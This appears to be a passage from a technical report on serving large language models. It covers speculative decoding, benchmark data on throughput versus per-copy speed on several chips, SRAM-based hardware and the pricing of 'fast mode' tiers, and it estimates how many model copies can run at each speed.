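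The best drafter also depends on the batch size. *Multi-Future Drafting* (2026) presents a drafter that was 10 to 18 per cent faster than every published alternative with one or two requests in the batch, but 25 to 36 per cent slower than the best of them with 32. The main model accepted about as many of its tokens in both cases, but drafting them took longer in the larger batch.

Ma and colleagues measured energy, which limits output in data centres that are short of power. Using the best drafter for each batch size cut Qwen3-4B's energy per token by 56 per cent with one copy, but by only 19 per cent with 64. Drafting can still be necessary for speed. Four of their 11 models could not reach 100 tokens per second per copy at any batch size without drafting, but all four could with it.

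Requests to a live server arrive at their own pace, so the operator doesn't set the batch size directly. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, describe the time per request as a fixed cost *C₁* plus a cost *C₂* for each request being served at once. The number of requests being served equals the arrival rate times the time each one takes. Substituting this gives

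**time per request = C₁ ÷ (1 − arrival rate × C₂)**

In their tests, drafting always lowered *C₁* but usually raised *C₂*, except at very high acceptance rates. Suppose it halves *C₁* and raises *C₂* by 20 per cent. On a nearly idle server, requests finish twice as fast. At half the maximum load the server could handle without drafting, they finish 1.6 times as fast. At 80 per cent of that maximum, they take 2.5 times as long as without drafting. Above 83 per cent, the server can't keep up, so drafting reduces its capacity by a sixth.

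Kong and colleagues also found that the draft length that minimized *C₁* was much longer than the one that minimized *C₂*, so a length tuned on a single request is usually too long for a busy server. They suggest that the server choose the length based on estimates of its current load and acceptance rate.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Checking a draft requires more extra reading from memory in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, because each drafted token may need experts that the others don't. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. If experts were chosen at random, eight tokens would together need more than seven of them on average, so checking the tokens would mean reading about 3.5 times as many expert weights as for one token. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that drafting three tokens made Mixtral 39 per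 cent faster on code but slowed it by 54 per cent on maths.

Speculative decoding works better on newer models with many small experts. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) measured ten mixture-of-experts models with up to a trillion weights, drafting three tokens at a time. For a copy running alone, checking those three tokens and producing the next one took about twice as long as an ordinary step on Mixtral, 1.33 times as long on Kimi K2.5 and 1.27 times as long on DeepSeek-V3. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, which gives 2.95 tokens per step, Kimi K2.5 would run about 2.2 times faster and Mixtral about 1.5 times, ignoring drafting time.

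Part of the reason is that neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. In Qwen3-30B, four consecutive tokens need 2.4 times as many experts as one token, compared with 3.6 times if experts were chosen at random. Another reason is that experts make up 67 per cent of the model's weights, but reading them takes only 33 per cent of the step time on an H100. Ranjan and colleagues think fixed delays probably dominate the step time on the newer B200, which fits the gap between measured speeds and bandwidth limits on that chip.

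*Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that published results conflict on whether drafting helps a single copy of such a model. Draft length probably explains some of the conflict. Ranjan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gained most at or near a batch size of one. Ma and colleagues used a 16-token block drafter on Qwen3-Coder-30B and found that the energy saving rose from 32 per cent with one copy to 51 per cent with 64 copies. If routing were random, 16 tokens would need 64 per cent of the experts in that model, and four would need 23 per cent. A single copy has to read all of those extra experts for its own draft, while a large batch would read most of the experts even without drafting.

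Results for mixture-of-experts models also depend on the baseline. When Ma and colleagues stopped the GPU from replaying recorded kernel launches, the apparent energy saving for a single copy rose by 19 to 39 percentage points. Drafting appeared to save more because it removed delays that a well-tuned server doesn't have.

### Long contexts

Drafting can also help large batches when contexts are long, because the server reads each copy's KV cache once per step, no matter how many drafted tokens it checks. An H100 fits at most 61 copies of Llama-3.1-8B at 8,000 tokens of context, and each step then takes 24 milliseconds of reading. Checking five positions for each copy takes only about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Drafting could therefore raise each copy's speed from 42 to about 140 tokens per second, not counting the time spent drafting, without reducing the number of copies.

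Ranjan and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with inputs of about 32,000 tokens. At every batch size, checking drafted tokens took less time relative to an ordinary step than it did with short inputs.

The drafter also has to handle the long context, and one way to keep it fast is to have it read only part of the cache. *Vegas* (2026) uses the main model as its own drafter in this way, then checks the draft with the full cache. With Qwen3-8B, this began to speed up decoding at a batch size of 8 on competition maths and at a batch size of 1 on long documents. But a drafter that misses the relevant part of the text predicts poorly. *BudgetDraft* (2026) reports that with simple versions of this method, acceptance falls almost to zero at 16,000 tokens and the speed advantage disappears.

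### Text that drafters predict badly

A drafter's speed-up depends on what the model is writing. Every drafter that Ma and colleagues tested had more tokens accepted on code than on conversation. Every trained drafter also did worse on Romansh, a language with few speakers, than on English. With four drafted tokens, an acceptance rate of 0.5 yields 1.94 tokens per step and a rate of 0.2 yields 1.25. If each drafting run takes a tenth as long as a run of the main model, the speed-ups are 1.38 and 0.89, so at the lower rate even a copy running alone would be faster without drafting.

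N-gram drafters vary the most. Liu and colleagues found that when code edits largely repeated the input, n-gram drafting achieved up to twice the speed-up of EAGLE and EAGLE-3, but did worse when there was little overlap. Their accuracy can also change within one answer. During long reasoning on science questions, n-gram guesses improved as the model reused its own variables and phrases, then got worse as the model started writing the final answer.

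A speed quoted for a single copy writing code is therefore close to the best case. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds that single-request tests poorly predict performance with agents, because even one user's agents often send several requests at once. An operator who needs a guaranteed speed has to measure acceptance on the text the copies will write, at the batch size they will share.

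## What benchmarks show about speed and the number of copies

Public benchmarks cover many serving set-ups, which is useful because few operators can test them all. A typical benchmark plots throughput per chip against serial speed, so readers can convert any point on its curve into a number of copies per chip.

The table does this for Shan and colleagues' example of a tenfold speedup, with and without a correction for input tokens. The correction assumes eight input tokens for every output token, as in SemiAnalysis' standard test with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

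| | Slow setting | Fast setting | Slow ÷ fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per copy | 25 | 260 | 0.1 |
| Throughput per GPU | 5,900 | 200 | 30 |
| Copies per GPU, if throughput is all output | 236 | 0.77 | 307 |
| Copies per GPU, if eight ninths of it is input | 26 | 0.085 | 307 |

The number of copies falls 300-fold in both rows, but one row has nine times as many as the other. On 1,000 GPUs, the fast setting runs 770 copies in one row and 85 in the other.

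Another of Shan and colleagues' results can be used to check the method because it includes the number of requests. With GLM-5 on a GB300 NVL72 rack, 12 simultaneous requests ran at 154 tokens per second each, and total throughput was about 240 tokens per second per GPU. If the set-up used all 72 GPUs, the rack processed 17,280 tokens per second, of which a ninth, or 1,920, were output. Dividing 1,920 by 154 gives 12.5 copies, close to the actual 12, whereas including input tokens would have given 112.

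### InferenceX and AgentX

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark, runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips from NVIDIA and AMD. For each model and chip, it raises the number of simultaneous users step by step and records throughput and serial speed. The published curve includes only the points that no other tested setting beats on both measures.

Its older tests send unrelated requests of fixed length. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a newer test that replays 393 Claude Code sessions by SemiAnalysis staff. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The pauses between requests are mostly for tools and have a median of 3.84 seconds. About 44 per cent of the sessions include sub-agents, which can run in parallel.

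The replay contains none of the original text. SemiAnalysis divides each input into blocks of 64 tokens and replaces each block with a code, so requests that open with the same text still open with the same codes. The test fills these blocks with synthetic text, which lets the server reuse cached input as it would in a real session. A drafter's guesses on synthetic text would be a poor guide to its accuracy on real text, so AgentX sets the number of accepted draft tokens to an average measured on real coding text.

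SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* defines "concurrency" as the number of live agents. An agent counts as one whether it is waiting for a tool or has three busy sub-agents. Each simulated agent waits for an answer before sending the request that depends on it, so a faster server receives more requests in the same time. Measurement lasts an hour and starts in the middle of the sessions, after a warm-up that fills the caches.

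### From AgentX throughput to copies

AgentX totals need a much larger correction for input than the older tests do. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives 71,955 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second per user, for a model with 1.6 trillion weights. That total includes input tokens, so dividing it by 50 would overstate the number of copies on one GPU, giving 1,439. We can tell that input is included because, at $2.26 per GPU-hour, the total works out at $0.0087 per million tokens, which matches SemiAnalysis' price per million *total* tokens.

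The correction depends on the average request, but Quilici and colleagues report percentiles. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and the 90th percentiles were 272,000 and 2,200. They describe the lengths in the AgentX dataset as roughly log-normal, a distribution with a long upper tail. For such a distribution,

**average = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.28**

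This gives averages of about 130,000 input tokens and 970 output tokens, or 134 to 1. The formula's assumptions also imply 99th percentiles of about 680,000 and 8,600, nearly matching the reported 675,000 and 8,600. Dividing an AgentX total by 135 therefore gives a fair estimate of output throughput.

The table applies this to four chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*. The figures for the GB300 and AMD's MI355X come from SemiAnalysis' comparison of those two chips.

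| Chip | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second per chip | Copies writing per chip | Copies writing on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 30 | 87,616 | 22 | 22,000 |
| B300 | 50 | 71,955 | 11 | 11,000 |
| B300 | 100 | 8,337 | 0.62 | 620 |
| B300 | 200 | 4,418 | 0.16 | 160 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 100 | 65,387 | 4.8 | 4,800 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 150 | 18,646 | 0.92 | 920 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 200 | 3,017 | 0.11 | 110 |
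| GB300 NVL72 | 78 | 67,911 | 6.4 | 6,400 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 124 | 20,420 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 170 | 8,828 | 0.38 | 380 |
| MI355X | 78 | 36,512 | 3.5 | 3,500 |
| MI355X | 124 | 16,609 | 0.99 | 990 |
| MI355X | 170 | 5,434 | 0.24 | 240 |

On the B300, running each copy 6.7 times faster reduces the number of copies to 1/130 of the original. On the GB300, raising each copy's speed from 78 to 170 tokens per second, about 2.2 times faster, reduces the number to 1/17. Under Steinhardt's rule, almost a third of the copies would remain for the same speedup.

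The counts in the table include only copies that are writing. SemiAnalysis lists about 123, 32 and 9 live agents for the MI355X at the three speeds. If those agents shared one eight-chip server, there were about 15, 4 and 1.1 agents per chip, and the table's counts imply that between a fifth and a quarter of them were writing at each speed. The rest were waiting for tools or for a first token.

The number of live agents is a poor measure of how steeply the number of copies falls as speed rises, because it is counted per set-up and set-ups differ in size. On the GB300, live agents fall from about 617 to 6, a factor of about 100, while copies per chip fall by a factor of only 17, probably because the fast set-up used far fewer chips.

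The absolute numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The counts for the NVL72 racks may be too high, because SemiAnalysis' per-chip figures can leave out the prefill chips. Throughput at high speeds also varies between measurements. The table lists 3,017 tokens per second per chip for the GB200 at a speed of 200 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis' comparison with AMD's MI300X lists 4,622 at the higher speed of 229.

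Larger models have lower throughput per GPU at every speed per user. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a vendor's summary of the SemiAnalysis data, lists Kimi K3 on the B300 at 6,083 tokens per second per GPU when each user gets 50 tokens per second, about a twelfth of the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It lists 2,027 for Kimi K3 when each user gets 200. With the same mix of input and output, 1,000 GPUs would run about 900 copies of Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second, or 75 at 200.

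### Why the curve gets steeper

Suppose each step takes a fixed time, for reading weights and for delays, plus the same extra time for every copy in the batch. As the batch shrinks, serial speed approaches a top speed set by the fixed part alone. Rearranging the step time gives

**copies = (1 ÷ speed − 1 ÷ top speed) ÷ extra time per copy**

**throughput = (1 − speed ÷ top speed) ÷ extra time per copy**

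If the top speed is 200 tokens per second, raising the speed from 50 to 100 cuts the number of copies to a third. Raising it from 100 to 150 cuts the remaining number to a third again, as does raising it from 150 to 180. The same proportional cut therefore doubles the speed at the slow end but adds only 20 per cent near the top. Removing copies shortens the step a lot when the batch is large, but when the batch is small, most of the step time is fixed, so the chips do less work in nearly the same time.

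A 1 per cent gain in speed reduces the number of copies by about 1 ÷ (1 − speed ÷ top speed) per cent. The reduction is 2 per cent at half the top speed and 10 per cent at nine tenths of it.

GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, fits this pattern well. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, the GB200's output falls by a third, from 14,234 tokens per second per chip to 9,530, when the speed rises from 135 tokens per second per user to 187. If we take 291, the highest speed in the comparison, as the top speed, the formula also predicts a fall of a third.

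DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300 loses throughput faster than the formula predicts. If the top speed is set at 216 tokens per second, where SemiAnalysis' range ends, throughput should fall by a factor of 1.5 between 78 and 124 tokens per second and by a factor of 2 between 124 and 170. It actually falls by factors of 3.3 and 2.3. The formula assumes that the operator changes only the batch size, but each point on a published curve can have its own layout, software and number of chips. According to Quilici and colleagues, the GB300 spreads experts over 32 chips in the middle of its range, while the fast end of the curves uses plain tensor parallelism.

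Changes of set-up also cause sudden drops and some rises in the curves. On the B300, total throughput falls from 71,955 to 11,247 tokens per second per GPU between 50 and 75 tokens per second per user, where the best result switches from one serving program to another. It then falls by only a third between 75 and 150. On the GB200, throughput rises from 55,496 to 65,387 between 75 and 100, so an operator who needs 75 would get both more speed and more throughput from the set-up that delivers 100. The comparison tools draw a smooth line between such points, which can give a number of copies that no tested set-up achieved.

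### AA-AgentPerf

AA-AgentPerf is more direct because it fixes the speed and counts agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced it in June with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test replays coding agents' sessions on issues in public software projects. Each session has up to 200 turns, with a simulated delay after every tool call. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens, much shorter than in AgentX.

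At launch, the test doubled the number of agents until the server missed a target, then searched for the largest number that passed. To pass, three quarters of requests had to reach the target speed, and 95 per cent had to receive their first token within a time limit.

NVIDIA published these results for the slowest target:

| Chip | Agents per GPU | Agents per megawatt | Agents on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
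| GB300 NVL72 | 57.5 | 61,400 | 57,500 |
| H200 | 1.4 | 2,600 | 1,400 |

The GB300 runs 41 times as many agents per GPU, but only 24 times as many per megawatt because each GPU draws more power. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) also lists about 21,000 agents per megawatt for a single B300 server and 3,600 for the MI355X. The B300 and GB300 belong to the same generation, so the threefold gap between them shows how much the GB300 rack's fast links between GPUs increase the number of agents per megawatt on this test.

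The 57.5 agents per GPU most likely ran at 20 tokens per second, although NVIDIA labels its results as measured at 30. NVIDIA gives the test's three targets as 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, gives them as 20, 60 and 180, with limits of 10, 5 and 3 seconds for the first token. NVIDIA's launch announcement also refers to 20 and 60, and Vaughan lists the same result for the GB300 under 20. At 1.3 tokens per word, 20 tokens per second is only about 1.5 times human thinking speed by the measure used in *AI 2027*.

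NVIDIA's table has no agent counts for the faster targets, and its launch announcement describes the GB300's lead at 60 tokens per second only as "far more" agents per megawatt. The AgentX curve gives a rough idea of how far the number of copies falls at higher speeds, since the GB300 runs 94 per cent fewer copies at 170 tokens per second than at 78.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* counts agents, some of which are waiting for tools rather than writing at any given moment. The median output is about 150 tokens, and the tool delay is about 1 second. At 20 tokens per second, writing the output takes 7.5 seconds, so tools take up little of an agent's time. At 180 tokens per second, the fastest target, writing takes 0.8 seconds, which is less than the tool delay. The number of agents would then be more than twice the number of copies writing at once.

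Artificial Analysis has since dropped the fixed targets. It now tests set numbers of agents and publishes a curve of total throughput against speed, so the June counts are not directly comparable with newer results. The new totals include input served from the cache, as AgentX totals do, but the mix of input and output is different. If output lengths are also log-normal, the median of 150 tokens and the 95th percentile of about 2,000 imply an average of about 520. With 27,000 tokens of input, output throughput is then about 1/53 of the total. The same total at the same speed therefore means about 2.5 times as many copies as on AgentX.

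### How new hardware moves the curve

A better chip raises throughput at each speed and also raises the top speed. Because the top speed rises, the throughput ratio between generations depends heavily on the speed at which they are compared. Suppose an old chip has a top speed of 100 tokens per second, a new one has 200, and each copy adds the same time to a step on both. By the formula above, the new chip has 1.5 times the throughput of the old one at 50 tokens per second, 2.5 times at 75 and 10.5 times at 95. At 100, the old chip produces nothing, so the ratio is infinite.

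Most published gains are the largest ratio anywhere on the curve or the ratio at one chosen speed:

| Comparison | Test | Reported gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 over H100 | 75 tokens per second per user | up to 55 times | SemiAnalysis |
| GB200 NVL72 over a B200 server | DeepSeek R1, 125 tokens per second per user | up to 4.4 times per GPU | SemiAnalysis |
| GB300 NVL72 over GB200 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8,000 tokens in | up to 2.83 times | SemiAnalysis |
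| GB300 NVL72 over H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | up to 15 times per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| GB300 NVL72 over H200 | Kimi K3, AgentX | about 80 times per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 over GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX, 160 tokens per second per user | up to 30 times per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 over Blackwell NVL72 | DeepSeek R1 | 10 times per megawatt | CoreWeave |

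The chip's arithmetic may account for little of the gain from one generation to the next. The GB200 rack and the B200 server use GPUs of the same generation, but the rack can spread experts over 32 GPUs on fast links, while the server has only eight.

Adding GPU memory can increase the room for copies more than proportionally, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights fill about 800 GB at half a byte each. Eight GPUs with 192 GB each have about 740 GB left for caches, while eight with 288 GB each have about 1,500 GB, so 50 per cent more memory doubles the room for copies. Quilici and colleagues measured a similar difference. A B300 server kept about 43 million tokens of cache in GPU memory, compared with 22 million on a B200 server. The B300 server ran 384 agents with 91 per cent of their input already cached in GPU memory. The B200 server ran 196 agents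 with 73 per cent cached there, so it had to fetch more from slower memory or compute it again.

The figures for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300 generation, still come from companies that sell it or rent it out. NVIDIA ran SemiAnalysis' test itself and describes the results as pending SemiAnalysis' review. SemiAnalysis wrote that it had not verified CoreWeave's early figures either, and that NVIDIA had promised verifiable figures by the third quarter of 2026. Even if the thirtyfold gain is accurate, it applies at 160 tokens per second, where the GB300's throughput is already falling steeply. The gain should be smaller for operators running slow, cheap copies.

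Software improvements can also shift the curve, sometimes within weeks. An earlier edition of SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* listed the B300 as unable to reach 200 tokens per second per user on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the end of September, the same chip was producing 4,418 tokens per second per GPU at that speed.

### Traps in published figures

An operator may not be able to match a published curve, because the curve shows the best set-up at each speed. A company that runs one set-up for all its users gets a single point on the curve, and moving to another point can mean changing the software and the layout of the model. Results also depend on who tunes each system. In the first AA-AgentPerf results, NVIDIA supplied the set-ups for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis built those for the H200 and MI355X and warned that its own set-ups might have more room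 for improvement. Part of the 41-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 may therefore reflect tuning.

Serial speed can be high even when agents wait a long time for each answer to begin. AgentX has no fixed limit on this wait, and Quilici and colleagues note that some systems combine high throughput and decent speed with very slow first tokens. One change to the SGLang serving program raised output throughput on AgentX by 141 per cent but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Even with a wait of only 5 seconds, an agent that then receives 413 tokens at 100 per second averages 45 per second over the whole request.

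Benchmarks sometimes quote a speed that most tokens or requests reach, rather than an average. SemiAnalysis recommends comparing systems by a speed that 90 per cent of the gaps between tokens are short enough to meet, and Artificial Analysis uses one that 75 per cent of requests reach. The average copy is usually faster than either, so dividing throughput by the quoted speed somewhat overestimates the number of copies.

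Short prompts make high speeds look easier to reach. In that earlier edition of SemiAnalysis' cost comparison, the B200, B300 and GB300 could all serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user with 8,000 tokens of input, but none could on AgentX.

Chips can also rank differently by cost per token than by copies per chip. At 124 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 produces 23 per cent more per chip than the MI355X, but SemiAnalysis puts the MI355X's cost per token 25 per cent lower. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Google's Ironwood chip is also cheaper per token than the B300 at 100 tokens per second, although its throughput is lower across much of the range. Throughput per chip is the relevant figure when the set of chips is fixed.

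Figures per megawatt depend on which equipment's power the benchmark counts. AA-AgentPerf counts only the power of the GPUs and their memory, leaving out the other processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA's figures of 57.5 agents per GPU and 61,400 per megawatt work out to about 940 watts for each GB300. SemiAnalysis' figures for the same chip, 67,911 tokens per second per chip and 32 million per megawatt, work out to about 2,120 watts. At 2,120 watts per chip, and with NVIDIA's 57.5 agents per GPU, a megawatt would support about 27,000 agents instead of 61,400.

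## Fast modes and hardware built for speed

By *AI 2027*'s measure, 30 times human thinking speed requires about 390 tokens per second, and 50 times requires about 650. With conventional serving programs, GPUs running DeepSeek V4 Pro for coding agents reach at most a little over 200 tokens per second. Operators can go faster by using software that removes delays from ordinary GPUs, or by buying chips that keep the model's weights beside the arithmetic units. AI companies now sell fast service of both kinds, and their prices roughly indicate how many copies an operator gives up for the extra speed.

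### TileRT: one program that never stops

TileRT removes the pauses between kernels, the small programs that make up a decode step. It compiles the whole step in advance into a single kernel that stays on the GPU throughout generation. Some groups of threads in this kernel fetch the next weights while others multiply and others exchange results with neighbouring GPUs.

TileRT also gives whole GPUs different jobs. For GLM-5.1's sparse attention, one of the server's eight GPUs picks out the relevant parts of the cache, and the other seven do the rest of the attention work.

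Shan and colleagues measured the result for GLM-5 models with 8-bit weights on a single server containing eight B200s. The table compares TileRT with the best conventional results on any NVIDIA system.

| Input and output tokens | TileRT | Best conventional result | Best conventional result with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 340 | 181 | 114 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 494 | 256 | 136 |

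The version of TileRT that Shan and colleagues tested serves one copy per eight-GPU server, so 1,000 GPUs doing only decode would run 125 copies. TileRT leaves prefill to a conventional program such as vLLM, which needs its own GPUs. With 8,000 input tokens, Shan and colleagues report 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output. That fits a request that takes 3.5 seconds on 16 GPUs, with half a second of prefill on eight and 3 seconds of decode on the other eight. One prefill server could therefore feed about six decode servers, and 1,000 GPUs would run about 107 copies.

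For the slow end of the comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* lists a total of 2,792 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. In the table, this total is assumed to include input tokens, as SemiAnalysis' other totals for this test do.

| GLM-5 set-up, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 1,000 GPUs | Total output tokens per second |
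|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, B200 | 50 | 6,200 | 310,000 |
| Conventional, GB300 rack | 154 | 170 | 26,000 |
| TileRT on B200, shared prefill | 340 | 107 | 36,000 |

TileRT makes each copy 6.8 times faster than the slow setting does, but leaves only one copy for every 58. Nearly all of that loss comes from speeding copies up to about 150 tokens per second. An operator already running at that speed can use TileRT to more than double it and lose only about a third of the copies. Shan and colleagues conclude that the GB300 set-up produces more tokens per second per GPU than TileRT, 240 against 160. But the TileRT figure seems to include a whole prefill server for each copy, and sharing that server between copies puts TileRT ahead.

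TileRT's main weakness is that each new model takes a lot of work to support. Its developers have to decide in advance how to divide the matrices, what to keep on the chip and which GPU does what, and a new attention design can make much of that plan useless. In August 2026 the public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and SemiAnalysis had already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark as a generation old. SemiAnalysis had not yet tested TileRT on long coding sessions. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 input tokens cut TileRT's speed by 31 per cent, so its speed at 140,000 tokens could be much lower.

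Two Chinese companies sell models that run on TileRT. Z.ai offers GLM-5.1 at 400 tokens per second, according to *GLM-5.1 Reaching 400 Tokens/s* (2026). In June 2026, TileRT's developers reported more than 1,000 tokens per second from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with a trillion weights, on a single server with eight GPUs. That is 50 times human speed on ordinary GPUs, but the developers and Xiaomi adapted the model and the software to each other, which an operator can't do with every model.

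### Keeping the weights on the chip

A GPU stores the weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. SRAM is memory built into the processor. It is much faster because the data travels a short distance over many wires, but it takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds little of it.

Cerebras makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into chips. Each processor has about 900,000 cores, 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second. Groq's processors, called LPUs, are now part of NVIDIA's product line. According to NVIDIA, the Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 TB per second. The table applies these figures to a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight.

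| Processor | Memory | Time to read all of its memory once | Processors needed to hold 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 24 milliseconds | 7 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 3.3 microseconds | 1,000 |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 2.1 microseconds | 12 |

Each Cerebras wafer holds 44 GB, so a 500 GB model needs 12 wafers (500 / 44 = 11.4) before the system stores any KV cache. The 12 wafers have 28 GB to spare. Kimi K2.6, a model of this size, needs about 35 KB of cache per token. The next table gives the number of copies that would fit on more wafers. These numbers are upper limits because the chips also need room for intermediate results.

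| Wafers | Left for caches | Copies with 8,000 tokens | Copies with 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 GB | 100 | 6 |
| 16 | 204 GB | 730 | 45 |
| 24 | 556 GB | 2,000 | 120 |

One GB200 rack has as much fast memory as about 300 wafers, so SRAM systems perform worst when they must store long histories for many agents.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes how the company uses pipeline parallelism to spread a large model over several wafers. Pipelining doesn't shorten the time a copy spends waiting for weights, but on wafers that wait is tiny. Generating one Kimi K2.6 token requires reading 16 GB of weights, which takes less than a microsecond at a wafer's bandwidth. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, so nearly all of that time must go to something else, such as moving data across and between wafers.

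A Cerebras system should serve at least a dozen very fast copies of such a model at once, because each copy occupies only one of the 12 wafers at a time, whereas TileRT serves one copy per server. Cerebras announced a speed but not a number of copies, so we can't work out how many each wafer supports.

SRAM's extra bandwidth matters most for dense models. Serving a dense model with 70 billion 8-bit weights requires reading 70 GB for every token, which limits a server with eight B200s to about 910 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Better software can bring the server closer to that limit but can't raise it. Shan and colleagues note that Cerebras serves a dense model of this size faster than any eight-GPU server could. For GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 4-bit weights, the same server's limit is about 3,000 tokens per second, several times what TileRT reached. For such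 models, special chips gain more from shorter delays than from higher bandwidth.

### Groq and SambaNova

Groq cuts delays by having the compiler schedule every calculation and every transfer between chips in advance, so the chips don't need to stop and check whether data has arrived. A full rack, the Groq 3 LPX, links 256 LPUs and holds 128 GB, so a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight fills four racks.

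The LPUs have little room for caches, so NVIDIA pairs them with its Rubin GPUs. According to daily.dev's summary, the GPUs handle prefill, store the caches and run attention, while the LPUs run the experts and other feed-forward parts of each layer. The data for each token therefore crosses between the two kinds of chip twice per layer. A model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek V3, needs 122 crossings per token. At 1,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding, each crossing could take at most about 8 microseconds, even if the calculations took no time. The LPUs can also quickly draft tokens for a model that runs on the GPUs.

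In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that the Groq 3 LPX had generated 3,400 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, in a test by Artificial Analysis. At 4 bits, the model's weights take up about 16 GB, an eighth of one rack's memory, so the result is a weak guide to the speed of a model that fills four racks. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Peddie describes the LPX as a product for very small batches, which suggests that it too gains speed by running fewer copies in parallel.

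SambaNova's chips use three kinds of memory: SRAM, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that GPUs use, and ordinary computer memory. SambaNova can fit large models on fewer chips than Cerebras or Groq, but its chips must fetch whatever doesn't fit in SRAM from the two slower kinds. Like Groq, SambaNova plans the flow of data through the chip in advance for each model.

### What the laboratories sell

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a "fast mode", which runs the same model faster for a higher price. In its developer guide *Fast mode*, Anthropic promises up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, but not a shorter wait for the first token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the prices for the company's strongest public model. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI also promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the fast price as twice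 the standard price.

| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | 2 | about 1.6 (measured) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 |

The measured ratio is approximate because the two speeds come from different requests. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 53.7 at standard speed.

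Anthropic's fast modes probably run at around 130 to 150 tokens per second, well short of 390 tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5 a standard speed of 52.8 tokens per second, so a fast mode 2.5 times as fast would run at 132. Cerebras describes its 750 tokens per second as five times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies a fast mode speed of 150.

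OpenAI went further in August 2026, when *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced an "Ultrafast" tier that ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Only selected customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to admit more as capacity grew. Seven weeks later, it launched Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, gives its speed as up to 8 times standard, or roughly 430 tokens per second. OpenAI used its own models to write faster software for the GPUs.

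Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. In Cerebras' own test on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster on Ultrafast than at standard speed. If it generated tokens 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that token generation had taken 88 per cent of the original time, and that even instant generation would make the tasks only 8.7 times faster.

### What a price ratio reveals about copies

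Suppose an operator earns the same amount from each chip-hour at both speeds. The price per token must then rise by the same factor as throughput falls. Since the number of copies is throughput divided by speed,

**copies at standard speed ÷ copies at fast speed = price ratio × speed ratio**

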